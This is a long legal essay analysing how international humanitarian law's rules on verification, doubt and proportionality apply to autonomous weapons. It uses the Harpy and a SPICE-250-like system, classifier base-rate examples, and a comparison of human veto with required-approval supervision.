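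Sari starts from the other end, with the vehicle that the weapon will eventually hit:

1. The duty to verify attaches to the specific person or object under attack.
2. It is complete only when someone or something has identified that person or object as a lawful target.
3. When a weapon selects its own targets, no specific target exists at activation.
4. The user therefore cannot complete the duty at activation, and it stays open afterwards.

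The machine must then complete the verification, or hand control back to a human who does. Sari's argument leaves open whether the law lets a machine do this, but implies that the question must be answered. If only humans may make legal determinations, and one of those determinations can only be made after activation, no autonomous weapon could comply with the law. The ICRC does not hold that view, since it would permit some autonomous weapons.

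Sari also argues that the ICRC contradicts itself. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a shorter version of the argument, Sari points out that the ICRC disapproves of classifying objects as military objectives in advance, and that it wants attackers to keep gathering and analysing information during an attack where feasible. Sari concludes that if the attack begins at activation, a weapon that picks its own targets must itself evaluate information after that point.

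This charge is only partly fair. The ICRC makes an exception, "to some extent", for objects that are military by nature, the only objects it would let these weapons attack. It also wants users to be able to monitor and deactivate the weapon, so a human supervisor could evaluate the new information. The charge is stronger against an unmonitored weapon, which the ICRC would allow if the weapon can destroy or neutralise itself.

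There is also a reply to Sari's third step: a commander can know what kind of target a weapon will hit before knowing which one. If every ball in an urn is red, we know that the next one drawn will be red. Similarly, a commander who has good evidence that the only vessels in a stretch of sea are enemy warships can know that whatever the weapon hits will be a warship. The commander knows this only while the contents of the area stay the same, and no longer knows it if even one fishing boat enters.

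The two positions are similar for a short mission over empty sea. They differ more on a road or in a town, where the people and objects present keep changing. The ICRC would keep the weapon out of such places, while Sari would ask whether it can distinguish civilian from military well enough.

### What the law on mines shows

In support, the ICRC cites *Amended Protocol II*, a treaty adopted in 1996 that covers mines, booby-traps and similar devices. Like an autonomous weapon, a mine strikes some time after a person has set it, and that person does not know who or what will trigger it.

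Article 3(8) of the treaty defines indiscriminate use as "any placement" of a mine that is not on, or directed against, a military objective. It then repeats the rule on doubt for objects normally in civilian use, such as houses and schools. It also forbids placing a mine if the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Article 3(11) requires effective warning before soldiers lay mines that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. States applied versions of the rules on distinction, doubt and proportionality to the moment when soldiers lay the mine, which may be weeks before it explodes.

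The rules on mines are a precedent for proportionality, because States were willing to have soldiers weigh the harm from an explosion before anyone knew who would set it off. The rule on doubt helps the ICRC less than it first appears to. It applies to the house that soldiers are about to mine, which they can inspect and ask about, but doesn't tell them how to verify the status of whoever later opens the door.

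According to the ICRC, states tried to protect civilians from mines with fences, monitoring and limits on how long a mine stays live. Most states then banned anti-personnel mines because these measures had not been enough. The ICRC similarly proposes limiting where and when most autonomous weapons can be used and banning those that target people.

Sari rejects the comparison with mines because a mine only reacts to whatever disturbs it, while an autonomous weapon searches an area and compares what it finds with a profile. This difference is a good reason to expect fewer mistakes from the weapon, but it does not resolve the ICRC's concern, because the weapon's user knows no more about the eventual target than someone who lays a mine.

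### Other answers to when an attack begins

Article 49 does not define when an attack starts. In a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) describe two ways to determine the starting point.

One way to decide when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins is to ask when a person or object comes into direct danger. That could be when the weapon selects it for a strike or, earlier, when the weapon identifies it as a possible target. It could also be at activation, on the view that everyone in the area is in danger once the weapon starts comparing what it senses with its target profiles. The other way is to look for the human act that sets off the attack. Activating the weapon is then the closest equivalent to laying a mine, with a possible exception for a weapon that someone activates far away and that begins to search only when it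 arrives.

Other governments and scholars define an attack differently. The United States told the UN talks in 2019 that merely activating a weapon "might not constitute an 'attack' at all", and that a single firing might be only one part of an attack. The legal scholar Diego Mauri, whom Sari cites, thinks an attack occurs when a weapon releases force against a selected target. Another scholar, Jonathan Kwik, attributes much of the disagreement about whether autonomous weapons are lawful to these different definitions. He thinks the law would essentially rule out such weapons under the narrowest definition, which treats every firing as a separate attack.

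The starting point matters less if an early assessment remains accurate. Boulanin and colleagues found that states had not worked out detailed positions on how far ahead of an attack a user may assess it, but that most thought it depended on the surroundings. Users can make the assessment earlier in a static or controlled area without civilians, but they have to make it closer to the strike the more the area changes and the more likely civilians are to be there. Some states and experts go further and read the duty of "constant care" in Article 57 as requiring evaluation for as long as the weapon operates.

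This practical approach seems more useful than trying to determine exactly when an attack begins. A commander who activates a weapon over a busy road has poor information about what it will hit an hour later, whether or not the attack has legally started.

### Two weapons, task by task

Sari tests the argument on two configurations modelled on Israeli weapons. The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition that attacks air-defence radars. It flies to an area chosen before launch, circles while it searches for radar emissions, and compares what it detects with a library of known hostile systems. When it finds a match, it dives onto the radar, but it breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting. Its users can launch it without knowing where any radar is. According to a 2021 Brookings article that Sari cites, it can search for two and a half hours.

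Rafael's SPICE-250 is a guided bomb that can recognise targets through a camera. Rafael said in 2019 that the operator picks a type of target and assigns each weapon a particular target before release. Whether the bomb may switch to another target if it cannot find the assigned one depends on the user's policy and rules of engagement, and Rafael described automatic selection of a second target as a possible upgrade. Sari's example is a similar system that searches an area for mobile air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns whose positions are unknown, so it is more autonomous than the SPICE-250 in its standard use.

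| Task | Harpy | System modelled on the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People compile the signature library; the weapon detects radar emissions | People build the target profiles; the weapon searches with its camera and detects vehicles |
| Assessing reliability | People set how good a match must be; the weapon assesses each match | The same division, but the weapon compares images with features it has learned |
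| Characterising the target in law | People decide before launch that hostile radars are military objectives | People decide this before launch for each category of vehicle |
| Confirming the specific target | The weapon, just before it dives | The weapon, which also ranks the vehicles it finds and tracks its choice until impact |

In both cases people make the legal judgment about the category, and the machine determines whether a particular object belongs to it. Sari considers the Harpy's role in this modest. The emission it detects is also the feature that makes the object a hostile radar, so the evidence closely matches the legal category. The Harpy also strikes as soon as it confirms the match, so it does not have to track a target for long.

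The Harpy may not be able to verify a target by matching a radar's signature alone. The signature can reveal the radar's model without revealing who is operating it, and opposing armies sometimes own the same model. Whether a match identifies an enemy radar therefore depends on where the commander sends the weapon and what else is transmitting there. Mission planners still have to find out what else is transmitting in the area, even if they do not know where the enemy's radars are.

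The second system does much more. It has no single signal to rely on, so it looks for shapes and other visual features typical of a self-propelled gun. The system is only as reliable as the connection between those features and what matters in law. It must also track the same vehicle from detection to impact. If two vehicles pass behind a building and it follows the wrong one out, its earlier confirmation does not apply to the vehicle it is now tracking.

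Rafael says the weapon learns the characteristics of its targets before the strike. If this only means that engineers train the weapon and people then approve the result, people still make the legal judgment. Sari warns that the division between the people's role and the system's becomes less clear if the system can adjust its own target profiles or confidence threshold. A system that loosens its criteria for identifying a self-propelled gun is no longer just applying the category that a lawyer approved. The ICRC goes further and considers weapons likely to be indiscriminate by nature if learning changes how they function after activation.

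### Proportionality before the target is known

Proportionality is harder to settle in advance than the target's status. An enemy radar is a military objective whether it stands in a field or beside an apartment block, but destroying it may harm far more civilians in the second case. Someone has to know where the target is and what surrounds it before weighing the civilian harm against the military advantage.

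Sari concludes that the rule applies only once the weapon has selected a specific target. The same is true of the duty in Article 57(3) to choose, among targets that offer a similar military advantage, the one whose attack is expected to endanger civilians least. A system that ranks several guns cannot comply with that duty until it has found them. The ICRC agrees that the user cannot specifically assess a strike whose details are unknown, but requires the user to ensure before activation that every possible strike would be proportionate.

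Suppose a commander wants to send a Harpy over a district with five possible radar sites, each equally likely. Four are in open fields, where a strike would harm no civilians, and one is beside an apartment block, where a strike would kill about 20. The ICRC's test rules out the launch because the strike beside the apartment block would be disproportionate, even if the average expected toll of four deaths would be acceptable for destroying a radar. The commander would have to exclude that site from the search area or use another weapon.

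On Sari's view, the assessment becomes due when the weapon selects a radar. If it selects the one beside the apartment block, a seeker that looks for radar emissions cannot detect the people living next door, so the commander could hardly launch on the assumption that the weapon will make the assessment. For a weapon as simple as the Harpy, Sari's approach therefore also gives the commander a reason to choose a smaller search area.

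The military advantage is sometimes easier to predict. The ICRC accepts that a force attacking an enemy's whole air-defence system may judge each radar's value as part of that larger attack, as long as the attack has defined limits. A commander can then estimate a radar's military value before knowing which one the weapon will find, but still cannot predict the harm to civilians in the apartment block. Daniele Amoroso, another scholar whom Sari cites, thinks proportionality can be adequately settled at the planning stage only for planned missions with weapons that do not loiter.

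Sari describes several options for cases where the assessment has to come after activation. One is for the weapon to send its sensor findings to a human, who makes the assessment before the weapon strikes. This keeps a human in the loop for those strikes, but it takes time and needs a working communications link. Another is for the machine to make the assessment itself, but Sari reports near-universal agreement that proportionality is among the hardest rules to apply, and considers current AI unable to apply it.

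The remaining option is to program the weapon to break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians or their property. This is technically less demanding, because the weapon has to detect a house but does not have to assess how much the house matters. It would also make the weapon much less useful, since a strike in almost any inhabited place endangers some civilian property. The result would resemble the ICRC's restriction to areas without civilians, except that the commander would have to rely on the weapon's sensors to detect civilians and their property at the time of the strike.

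## Whether a machine can apply the rule on doubt

A weapon that compares what it senses with a target profile can produce a score for how well the two match. Engineers can program it to strike only when the score is above some level, say 0.9 out of 1. This looks a lot like the rule on doubt, which also makes holding fire the default. Lawyers disagree about whether such a weapon is applying the rule.

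### Three answers

Sari argues that a machine can apply the rule on doubt. The rule sets out what must happen when the information about a target falls short of the required standard, but not who or what must apply that standard. A weapon that holds fire below the set score does not treat the object as a military objective, which is all the rule requires. Whether 0.9 is high enough is a question about the programming, and depends on whether a reasonable commander would accept that level in the circumstances.

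Damian Copeland, a colonel who has served as director of operations and international law in the Australian Defence Force, reads the text differently. In a 2025 book that Sari quotes, Copeland writes that some rules are written with "distinctly human cognition" in mind, and gives the words "recognise" and "doubt" as examples. A state may therefore conclude that the law requires people to perform, or directly control, the functions those rules govern. Copeland's clearest case is Article 52(3), the rule on doubt about objects normally in civilian use.

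Copeland does not object to all use of machines in targeting. In the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024), he proposed that states add a "functional review" to their legal checks on new weapons. For each targeting function the software performs, reviewers would identify the rule that governs it, test the software in scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactics, and decide how much human control the function needs. A weapon might pass in only some settings. Australia has added this step to its own guide on a trial basis.

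The argument from vocabulary is not very strong by itself. Article 41 of the Protocol protects a soldier if the enemy recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, that the soldier is out of combat. Umbrello and Wood point out in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* that the soldier therefore keeps this protection even when the enemy fails to notice. So "recognise" sets a standard for the attacker to meet, regardless of the attacker's mental state. "In case of doubt" can also be read to mean that the evidence does not settle the question.

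But a person can doubt a target because of details that nobody told them to check. A soldier with orders to fire on a certain model of truck may see mattresses tied to the roof and wonder whether the people inside are refugees. In a program that only compares a score with 0.9, the mattresses make no difference unless they change the score.

The ICRC bases its case on this problem. It argues that a person's legal status depends on conduct, intent and context, which vary without limit, while a target profile is general and written in advance. It concludes that judgements of status "cannot be reduced to mathematical formulae or numerical values" for use in a target profile. If that is right, a higher confidence threshold does not help, because the weapon can match a person to the profile with near certainty even when the profile leaves out the fact that protects that person.

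Sari accepts that whether a machine can apply the rule on doubt depends on how sophisticated it is and where it operates. Sari and the ICRC therefore disagree partly about whether better technology could ever change the legal answer.

### Four cases

The ICRC has discussed versions of all four cases below. The other two columns apply Copeland's and Sari's general arguments to them.

| Possible target | ICRC | Copeland's argument | Sari's argument |
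|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy air-defence radar | A machine may do the matching if the user has judged every possible strike beforehand | Article 52(3) does not apply, so its wording reserves nothing to people | A machine may decide on the score |
| Requisitioned lorry | Not suitable for a target profile | Unclear, because Article 52(3) may not cover lorries | Only if the machine can tell how the enemy is using the lorry now |
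| Civilian who may be taking part in hostilities | Not suitable | A person must judge, if Article 50(1) covers doubt about conduct | Only if the machine can detect participation |
| Soldier who may be surrendering | Not suitable | A person must judge, because Article 41 speaks of recognising | Only if the machine can detect surrender |

Copeland's argument could require a human to judge whether enemy troops are using a house but not whether they are using a lorry, which is odd because the second judgement may be just as hard.

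Radar is the easiest target for a machine to identify, as with the Harpy, although a matching signal may not reveal whose radar it is. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), the philosopher Nathan Wood defends autonomous weapons against the charge that they cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers, but grants that radar-seeking missiles may home in on civilian radar stations.

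An army may requisition a lorry to carry soldiers to the front. The lorry looks the same on the way back, when it may be carrying vegetables and may no longer be a lawful target. Wood notes that both Russia and Ukraine, short of equipment, have used civilian vehicles for supplies, for evacuating the wounded and for rapid assaults. Identifying a vehicle's model, even perfectly, doesn't show whether it is being used for an assault or an evacuation. A weapon might do better if it had followed the vehicle since troops climbed in, but that would require much more than matching a stored shape.

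Even a full view of what a civilian is doing may not show whether soldiers may attack him, because that can depend on his purpose. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian stealing weapons from a military base. A camera would record the same movements whether he meant to sell the weapons for his own gain or to help the enemy, but he keeps his protection only in the first case. In the second, he is participating in hostilities and soldiers may attack him while he does it.

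Wood accepts that lookouts, people who call in mortar fire by phone and people who plant bombs are hard for a machine to identify. He suggests a conservative program that treats everyone as a civilian until there is conclusive evidence that they are taking part in the fighting. He thinks machines can recognise some of that evidence, such as a person aiming a weapon at friendly troops or at people who are protected from attack. Aiming at protected people is too broad a test, because a shopkeeper who points a rifle at looters is aiming at civilians but has not joined the war.

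Maya Brehm took a stricter view in *Targeting People* (2019), a policy note for Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons. She argued that detecting a firearm would not show that its holder was a lawful target, even when combined with data on clothing, gestures, height and location. She also worried about the usual remedy of clearing people out of the area before using the weapon, because soldiers may then expect anyone still there to show that he is not a target. That would reverse the presumption of civilian status.

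### Surrender

The rule on doubt protects people who may be civilians, so it does not cover an enemy soldier who may be giving up. Article 41 covers him if he "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". Wood stresses the word "clearly". It is up to the soldier to make his intention plain, for instance by dropping his weapon and raising his hands or by hoisting a white flag, so attackers do not have to guess at it. According to Wood, machines can reliably recognise such gestures, and some weapons platforms already have this ability.

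The ICRC replies that states have never agreed on a single way to surrender. Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. It also warns that, in sensor data, a soldier laying down his rifle and raising his hands may look like one about to shoulder his rifle and fire. Neither side gives error rates, so it is hard to say how often a machine would confuse the two.

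A threshold on the match score would not protect a soldier who has just surrendered. He is still wearing the enemy's uniform, so he matches the profile as well as he did a minute earlier, and a higher threshold would only require stronger evidence that he is an enemy soldier. The weapon would need a separate detector for surrender, and a sensible designer would give it a low threshold, so that fairly modest evidence would stop the strike.

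There may also be no single standard to program. Umbrello and Wood imagine a column of tanks that meets a platoon armed only with rifles. They argue that the tank crews should treat the platoon as out of combat, because it cannot hurt the tanks or call for help. If ordinary infantry were travelling with the tanks, the platoon would be a lawful target because it could shoot the infantry. On this view, each type of autonomous weapon might need its own standard, depending on what can harm it and whom it is protecting. Wood has since argued more narrowly that nobody is defenceless unless already captured or incapacitated, a standard that is closer to how armies behave and easier to program.

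### What a match score measures

A modern recognition system's score usually reflects how closely an image resembles its training examples. The legal test is whether the particular person or object is a lawful target, given everything the attacker could feasibly find out. Suppose a weapon identifies a vehicle as a certain model of truck with 99 per cent certainty, and the enemy is using three in ten of the trucks of that model in the area. Without other information, the chance that the truck is a military objective is about 30 per cent.

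The score can be inaccurate even as a measure of resemblance. Engineers call a classifier calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that it correctly identifies about 90 per cent of the objects it scores at 0.9. They can calibrate the scores on test data, but the adjustment may fail once conditions change. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses two studies of the detectors that self-driving cars use to find objects. In one, recalibration improved the confidence scores in fog, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. In the other, a detector working on unfamiliar data erred mostly by missing objects. Both teams had set their thresholds on familiar data, and neither could guarantee a miss rate in the new conditions.

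A weapon that fails to detect a tank does not strike it. But if the weapon detects the tank and not the family standing next to it, the family's presence cannot cause it to break off the attack, however cautious its threshold for identifying tanks is.

A classifier may also rely on the wrong features. Much research on military target recognition uses synthetic aperture radar, which builds images from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. For over 25 years the main test has been MSTAR, a public set of such images showing ten military vehicles. According to *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026), deep networks now score about 99 per cent on it under standard conditions. But the networks only have to tell the ten vehicles apart, so the score does not show whether they can tell a military vehicle from a civilian one.

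The same study examined a newer and much larger dataset with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. A network shown only the background, with the vehicle removed, still named the correct type 63.3 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent for random guessing among 40 equally common types. When the scene changed, removing the background raised accuracy by 8 percentage points, presumably because it stopped the network from relying on scenery that was no longer informative. Accuracy also depended on how close the viewing angle was to the nearest angle in the training data, and having more training angles did not make up for a gap in coverage. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced the dataset, had already found that no single method coped with all the changes in imaging conditions.

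An ordinary classifier can also be very confident about an object that belongs to none of the categories it knows, because it has to choose one of them. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) tested this with lookalikes, including aircraft of types that the classifier had never seen. The usual method, which relies on the classifier's highest score, accepted 388 of these aircraft with high confidence. Raising the threshold was not enough to solve the problem, since some lookalikes got through even at 0.99. The paper's extra check caught 375 of the 388 aircraft, but only 189 of 281 birds in a similar test.

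Some evidence favours the threshold. *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026) describes a classifier for civilian traffic that declines to answer when its confidence is low. The researchers tested it on 311 examples from an unfamiliar dataset, recorded from a bicycle fitted with sensors. For minivans, the share of cases in which it declined rose from 2.4 to 25 per cent, while wrong answers hardly increased. Sari's argument requires this behaviour. But minivans were already one of the classifier's categories, so the test was easier than one with new kinds of vehicle.

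Public tests on military scenes provide less evidence about distinction than one might hope. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tested publicly available models on people and vehicles seen from the air and the ground, including small and partly hidden ones. The researchers merged cars, buses, tanks and military trucks into one class, "vehicle", so a model could score perfectly without distinguishing a bus from a tank. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, extended a set of drone images of military scenes to thermal and night-time conditions because the original did not cover the range of real situations. A survey, *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), adds that a recognition system must withstand jamming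 and deliberate attempts to fool it.

Armed forces may have better systems and data than these, but they rarely publish results. The public figures measure how well software recognises types of object. They do not measure how well it can judge whether an army is using a particular lorry, or whether a particular man is fighting.

### The same classifier in two places

How far an attacker should trust a match also depends on how common military targets are in the area. In a hypothetical example, a classifier detects 95 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilian ones, and a commander uses it in two areas with 2,000 vehicles each.

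| | Mostly civilian area | Evenly mixed area |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 100 | 1,000 |
| Civilian vehicles | 1,900 | 1,000 |
| Military vehicles flagged | 95 | 950 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 95 | 50 |
| Chance that a flagged vehicle is military | 50% | 95% |

In the mostly civilian area, a flagged vehicle is as likely to be civilian as military, even though the classifier correctly identifies 95 per cent of vehicles in both areas. Civilian vehicles are so numerous there that the 5 per cent flagged by mistake are as many as the military vehicles flagged correctly.

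An even chance does not meet a balance of probabilities, let alone reasonable certainty, and most people would call it substantial doubt in the British sense. Schmitt and Schauss's weighing of value against harm might still allow a strike on a very valuable vehicle. In the mixed area, 95 per cent clearly meets a balance of probabilities and plausibly amounts to reasonable certainty. Only the literal reading of the Protocol would clearly rule out an attack at that level. The weapon would still strike 50 civilian vehicles if it attacked everything it flagged.

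This is a problem for any weapon that uses the same threshold everywhere. If its engineers calibrated it on an even mix of vehicles, its estimate of 95 per cent for a flagged vehicle would be correct in the mixed area but far too high in the mostly civilian one, and its output would not show the difference. To reach 95 per cent in the mostly civilian area while still detecting 95 military vehicles, it could wrongly flag only 5 of the 1,900 civilian ones, or about 0.26 per cent, which is a nineteenth of its actual error rate.

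*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* criticises opponents of these weapons for treating reliability as a simple measure. The example supports this criticism, but the criticism applies equally to a manufacturer who advertises a weapon as 95 per cent accurate. Somebody has to estimate what is in the area, set the threshold accordingly, and revise it if the enemy's vehicles leave. A machine might be able to help with these tasks, but a rule to fire above 0.9 does not perform them.

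Wood's argument, if correct, would make such mistakes easier to accept. He imagines an enemy headquarters with five to ten civilians inside. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. An armed drone would pick out the soldiers by their uniforms, but would also kill three to five civilians because it would mistake mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. He argues that the commander is attacking the headquarters in both cases, so the dead civilians are incidental harm and the law favours the drone because it kills fewer of them.

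The drone seems better than the bomb if those are the only choices, but the argument depends on there being one military objective that contains everybody. The 2,000 vehicles are not inside a headquarters. A civilian car struck on an ordinary road is itself the object of the attack, at least if each strike counts as a separate attack, as the ICRC holds.

### People are unreliable too

Heller (2023) criticised opponents of autonomous weapons for comparing these weapons with an idealised human, when real soldiers are often no better placed than a machine to know who is a civilian. Wood points out that when nobody is fighting, human soldiers cannot tell fighters without uniforms from the people around them either, so the law requires soldiers to hold their fire until someone takes part in hostilities, and a machine can hold its fire too.

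Wood adds that whether soldiers have broken the law depends on the information reasonably available to them. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear a wounded man scream, and must spare him if the man can no longer defend himself. The pilot of a fast jet often cannot know that the man is wounded, and is not legally required to. Wood would apply the same standard to autonomous weapons, according to their sensors and distance from the fighting.

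The arithmetic of the two areas supports this reply. A human sentry who correctly identified 95 per cent of both military and civilian vehicles would also be wrong about half the vehicles he flagged in the mostly civilian area. He would do better than the machine only if he used other knowledge, for example that it is market day and most of the trucks are probably carrying food.

But soldiers in doubt can often find out more. A soldier at a checkpoint can shout, wait or ask someone who lives there, and Wood's infantryman can take a second look. A weapon that can only strike or hold fire has fewer ways to find out more, although designers could let some weapons circle and look again. A threshold that is too low for the area can also cause more mistakes than a tired soldier who misjudges a truck, because it affects every weapon that uses it until somebody corrects it.

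The reply therefore refutes the claim that a machine must be free of error before anyone may rely on it, but it does not show that machines already judge status as well as people do. A useful test would have soldiers and software judge the same vehicles and people, in the same proportions as in the area where the army plans to fight, and count how many civilians each would have attacked.

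## What a power to veto does in law

Additional Protocol I has no rule written for a supervisor who can stop a weapon but does not have to approve its targets. The closest is Article 57(2)(b), under which an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the attack would cause excessive civilian harm. A supervisor who vetoes a strike for one of these reasons is doing what the article requires. The law's requirements are less clear when the supervisor is unsure about a target or never had time to look at it.

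### Stopping an attack and checking a target

Suppose the planners of an ordinary air raid have verified that enemy troops occupy a school, but a pilot on the way to bomb it sees children in the yard and no soldiers. The article requires the pilot to break off, even if the planners did everything right. Sari finds this reasoning in the ICRC's commentary on the 1973 draft of the Protocol, which dealt separately with those who launch an attack, since the planners' observations may have been partly wrong and the situation may have changed. The duty to cancel was a further check after somebody had already verified the target.

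Anyone who plans an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, whether or not anything looks wrong, but the duty to cancel an attack arises only once it becomes apparent that the attack would be unlawful.

The two duties may also bind different people. The duty to verify falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", whereas Article 57(2)(b) does not specify who must act. Bo (2022) reports in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* that lawyers have read it as binding individuals, including those who carry out an attack. Bo would include the operator of an autonomous weapon, but concedes that someone could distinguish monitoring an attack from carrying it out. Under that distinction, the one person still able to prevent the strike would have no duty to do so. Since the article leaves this open, it seems better to read it as binding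 whoever can stop the attack.

The duties differ most when the people involved learn nothing. Planners who learn nothing about a building have no grounds for attacking it, whereas a pilot who learns nothing new on the way there goes ahead with the raid. That is reasonable because the planners have already checked the target. But when a weapon selects its own targets, nobody has checked the particular lorry it has found. The supervisor's glance at a screen may be the only time a human considers that lorry, and a supervisor who is waiting for something to "become apparent" will let the weapon strike if nothing does.

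Supervisors can't avoid the duty by looking away. The ICRC describes it as a duty to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack. A supervisor who switched off the video feed so that nothing could become apparent would breach that duty.

### Cancelling an attack or deciding on one

Lawyers disagree about when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins, and the answer affects which of these duties the supervisor has. Suppose a loitering weapon has picked out a lorry on a road and will dive on it in twenty seconds unless the supervisor stops the attack.

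In the ICRC's view, the attack began when somebody activated the weapon. A veto therefore cancels an attack already under way, and the supervisor must use it if it becomes apparent that the lorry is civilian. Mauri thinks an attack begins only when a weapon releases force against a selected target. If so, the supervisor is still taking part in the decision whether to attack, and must first do everything feasible to verify that the lorry is a military objective. Letting the twenty seconds run out would then amount to deciding to attack.

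A supervisor who could veto a strike but does nothing has still made a decision. The test in Britain's military manual is whether a person has discretion over how the attack is carried out, and a supervisor who can prevent the strike altogether has plenty. The supervisor also knows that the weapon will strike if nobody intervenes.

The ICRC is generally the stricter party in this debate, but its view of timing gives the supervisor the lighter duty. It puts most of the burden on whoever activates the weapon, who must already have judged every strike it could make. The difference matters less when the same person activates and supervises the weapon.

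The rule on doubt may narrow the difference further. Article 50(1) has no time limit, so a supervisor who doubts whether the man on the screen is a civilian must consider him one, even if the attack has legally begun. It would be strange to consider him a civilian and also maintain that it has not become apparent that he is not a military target. Together, the two articles seem to require a veto.

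The combined reading is open to a textual objection, because "becomes apparent" normally means that there is evidence of something, and the drafters wrote "in case of doubt" elsewhere when they wanted a lower threshold. The reading also works better for people than for objects, since Article 52(3) probably does not cover the lorry.

### The argument that a veto reverses the default

Suppose, then, that the supervisor has looked at the man on the screen and still cannot tell whether he is a civilian. The following argument comes from combining the rule on doubt with the way these weapons work:

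1. If an attacker's doubt about whether a person is a civilian remains unresolved, the attacker must not attack.
2. Under a veto arrangement, if the supervisor's doubt remains unresolved and the supervisor does nothing, the weapon attacks.
3. Therefore, the power to veto cannot by itself satisfy the rule on doubt.

"Doubt" here means more doubt than the law allows, and the argument works wherever the threshold lies. The second step simply describes the weapon.

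This conclusion does not mean that the strike is unlawful, because something other than the veto may have resolved the doubt. The most obvious possibilities are what people did before activating the weapon and what the weapon did afterwards.

**The doubt was settled before activation.** This reply fits the ICRC's position on activation and works well for a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles over open sea. The crew has little doubt about what is coming, so the supervisor's silence leaves no doubt unresolved.

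The reply is much weaker on a road with civilian traffic. The ICRC holds that instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own, because the duty to cancel an attack continues. If the supervisor can see something that the person who activated the weapon could not have known, the earlier judgement does not settle the supervisor's doubt. The ICRC has little need for the reply in this case, because it would not allow the weapon on that road.

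**The machine holds fire when in doubt.** Sari takes this position, but was writing about autonomous weapons in general, not vetoes. If Sari is right, when the supervisor stays silent, the machine strikes only targets that have passed its test. By default it still does not attack doubtful targets, and the veto is an extra check.

According to *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023), states seem to agree that people may use autonomous functions to carry out parts of the judgements the law requires, but not on how far people may rely on them. The ICRC holds that technical features such as a self-deactivation mechanism do not in themselves satisfy the duty to take feasible precautions. Even if we accept Sari's view and the machine's threshold is sensible, a difficulty remains when the machine's confidence score is high but the supervisor is unsure. For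 example, the machine may report a 97 per cent match with an enemy fighter while the supervisor sees a man who seems to be carrying a spade.

It is hard to see why the machine's confidence should override the supervisor's doubt. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that commanders decide on the basis of information "from all sources" reasonably available to them at the time, and the supervisor is one of those sources. Sari also accepts that if people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine can, they must take part, other things being equal. So the machine's threshold can answer the argument when nobody has any further doubt about a target, but it cannot resolve a doubt the supervisor has.

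**The supervisor has orders to veto whenever unsure.** This reply disputes the conclusion. A commander can order supervisors to stop any strike they have doubts about, and Articles 50(1) and 57(2)(b), read together, suggest that the law already requires them to. Supervisors need not abandon the target for good, because Article 57(2)(b) also allows them to suspend an attack while they take another look. If the supervisor follows the order, no attack goes ahead while doubt remains, as the rule requires.

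The order to veto when unsure works for targets the supervisor has looked at, provided there is time to press the button. Whether there usually is has to be judged from evidence about human reaction times. But the order's meaning is unclear for targets the supervisor has not looked at. If "unsure" covers only doubts the supervisor has noticed, the weapon strikes everything that nobody inspected. If it also covers targets the supervisor has no view about, the supervisor must veto everything uninspected. The commander has then in effect required approval for each strike, which the supervisor gives by not pressing the button.

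Even then, the two differ if the supervisor faints or the enemy jams the radio link. A weapon that needs approval will not fire, but one that the supervisor can only veto will go ahead with the attack unless its designers have programmed it to stop.

### Four hundred targets

Most targets can easily go uninspected. In a hypothetical case, a weapon proposes 400 targets, 360 lawful and 40 civilian. They arrive four at a time, and the supervisor has time to inspect only one of each four, chosen at random. The supervisor recognises 70 per cent of the civilian targets inspected and never refuses a lawful one.

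The supervisor inspects 100 targets. On average 90 of these are lawful and 10 are civilian, and the supervisor recognises 7 of the 10. Nobody inspects the other 300, of which 270 are lawful and 30 are civilian.

| | No supervision | Veto | Required approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian targets struck | 40 | 33 | 3 |
| Lawful targets struck | 360 | 360 | 90 |
| Civilian share of all strikes | 10% | 8.4% | 3.2% |

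The supervisor inspects the same targets with the same skill under both arrangements, and misses the same three civilian targets. The results differ only because of the 300 targets that nobody inspected, which the weapon strikes under a veto arrangement and leaves alone if it needs approval. Even a supervisor who never made a mistake would let the weapon strike 30 civilian targets under a veto arrangement. If the supervisor had time to inspect all 400 targets, the weapon would strike 12 civilian targets and 360 lawful ones under either arrangement.

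So are the 300 uninspected strikes lawful? That depends on whether the weapon's own checks, which are right nine times in ten, are good enough. An accuracy of 90 per cent easily meets a balance of probabilities, and some people might call it reasonable certainty. If it is enough, the strikes were within the rule on doubt before the supervisor did anything. If the law demands more, all 300 break the rules, including the 270 that hit lawful targets, because an attacker who fires without sufficient grounds does not comply with the law by being lucky. The seven vetoes make no difference either way. (In practice some of the 300 would have much stronger evidence behind them than others, and the average hides this.)

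A commander might reply that required approval gives up far too much. It spares 30 civilian targets but also 270 lawful ones, and if those are rocket launchers firing on a town, civilians there would suffer. This is a serious objection, and "feasible" in Article 57 does allow for military considerations. But it is an argument for trusting the machine's judgement on the 300 targets, and it does not show that the supervisor resolved any doubt about them.

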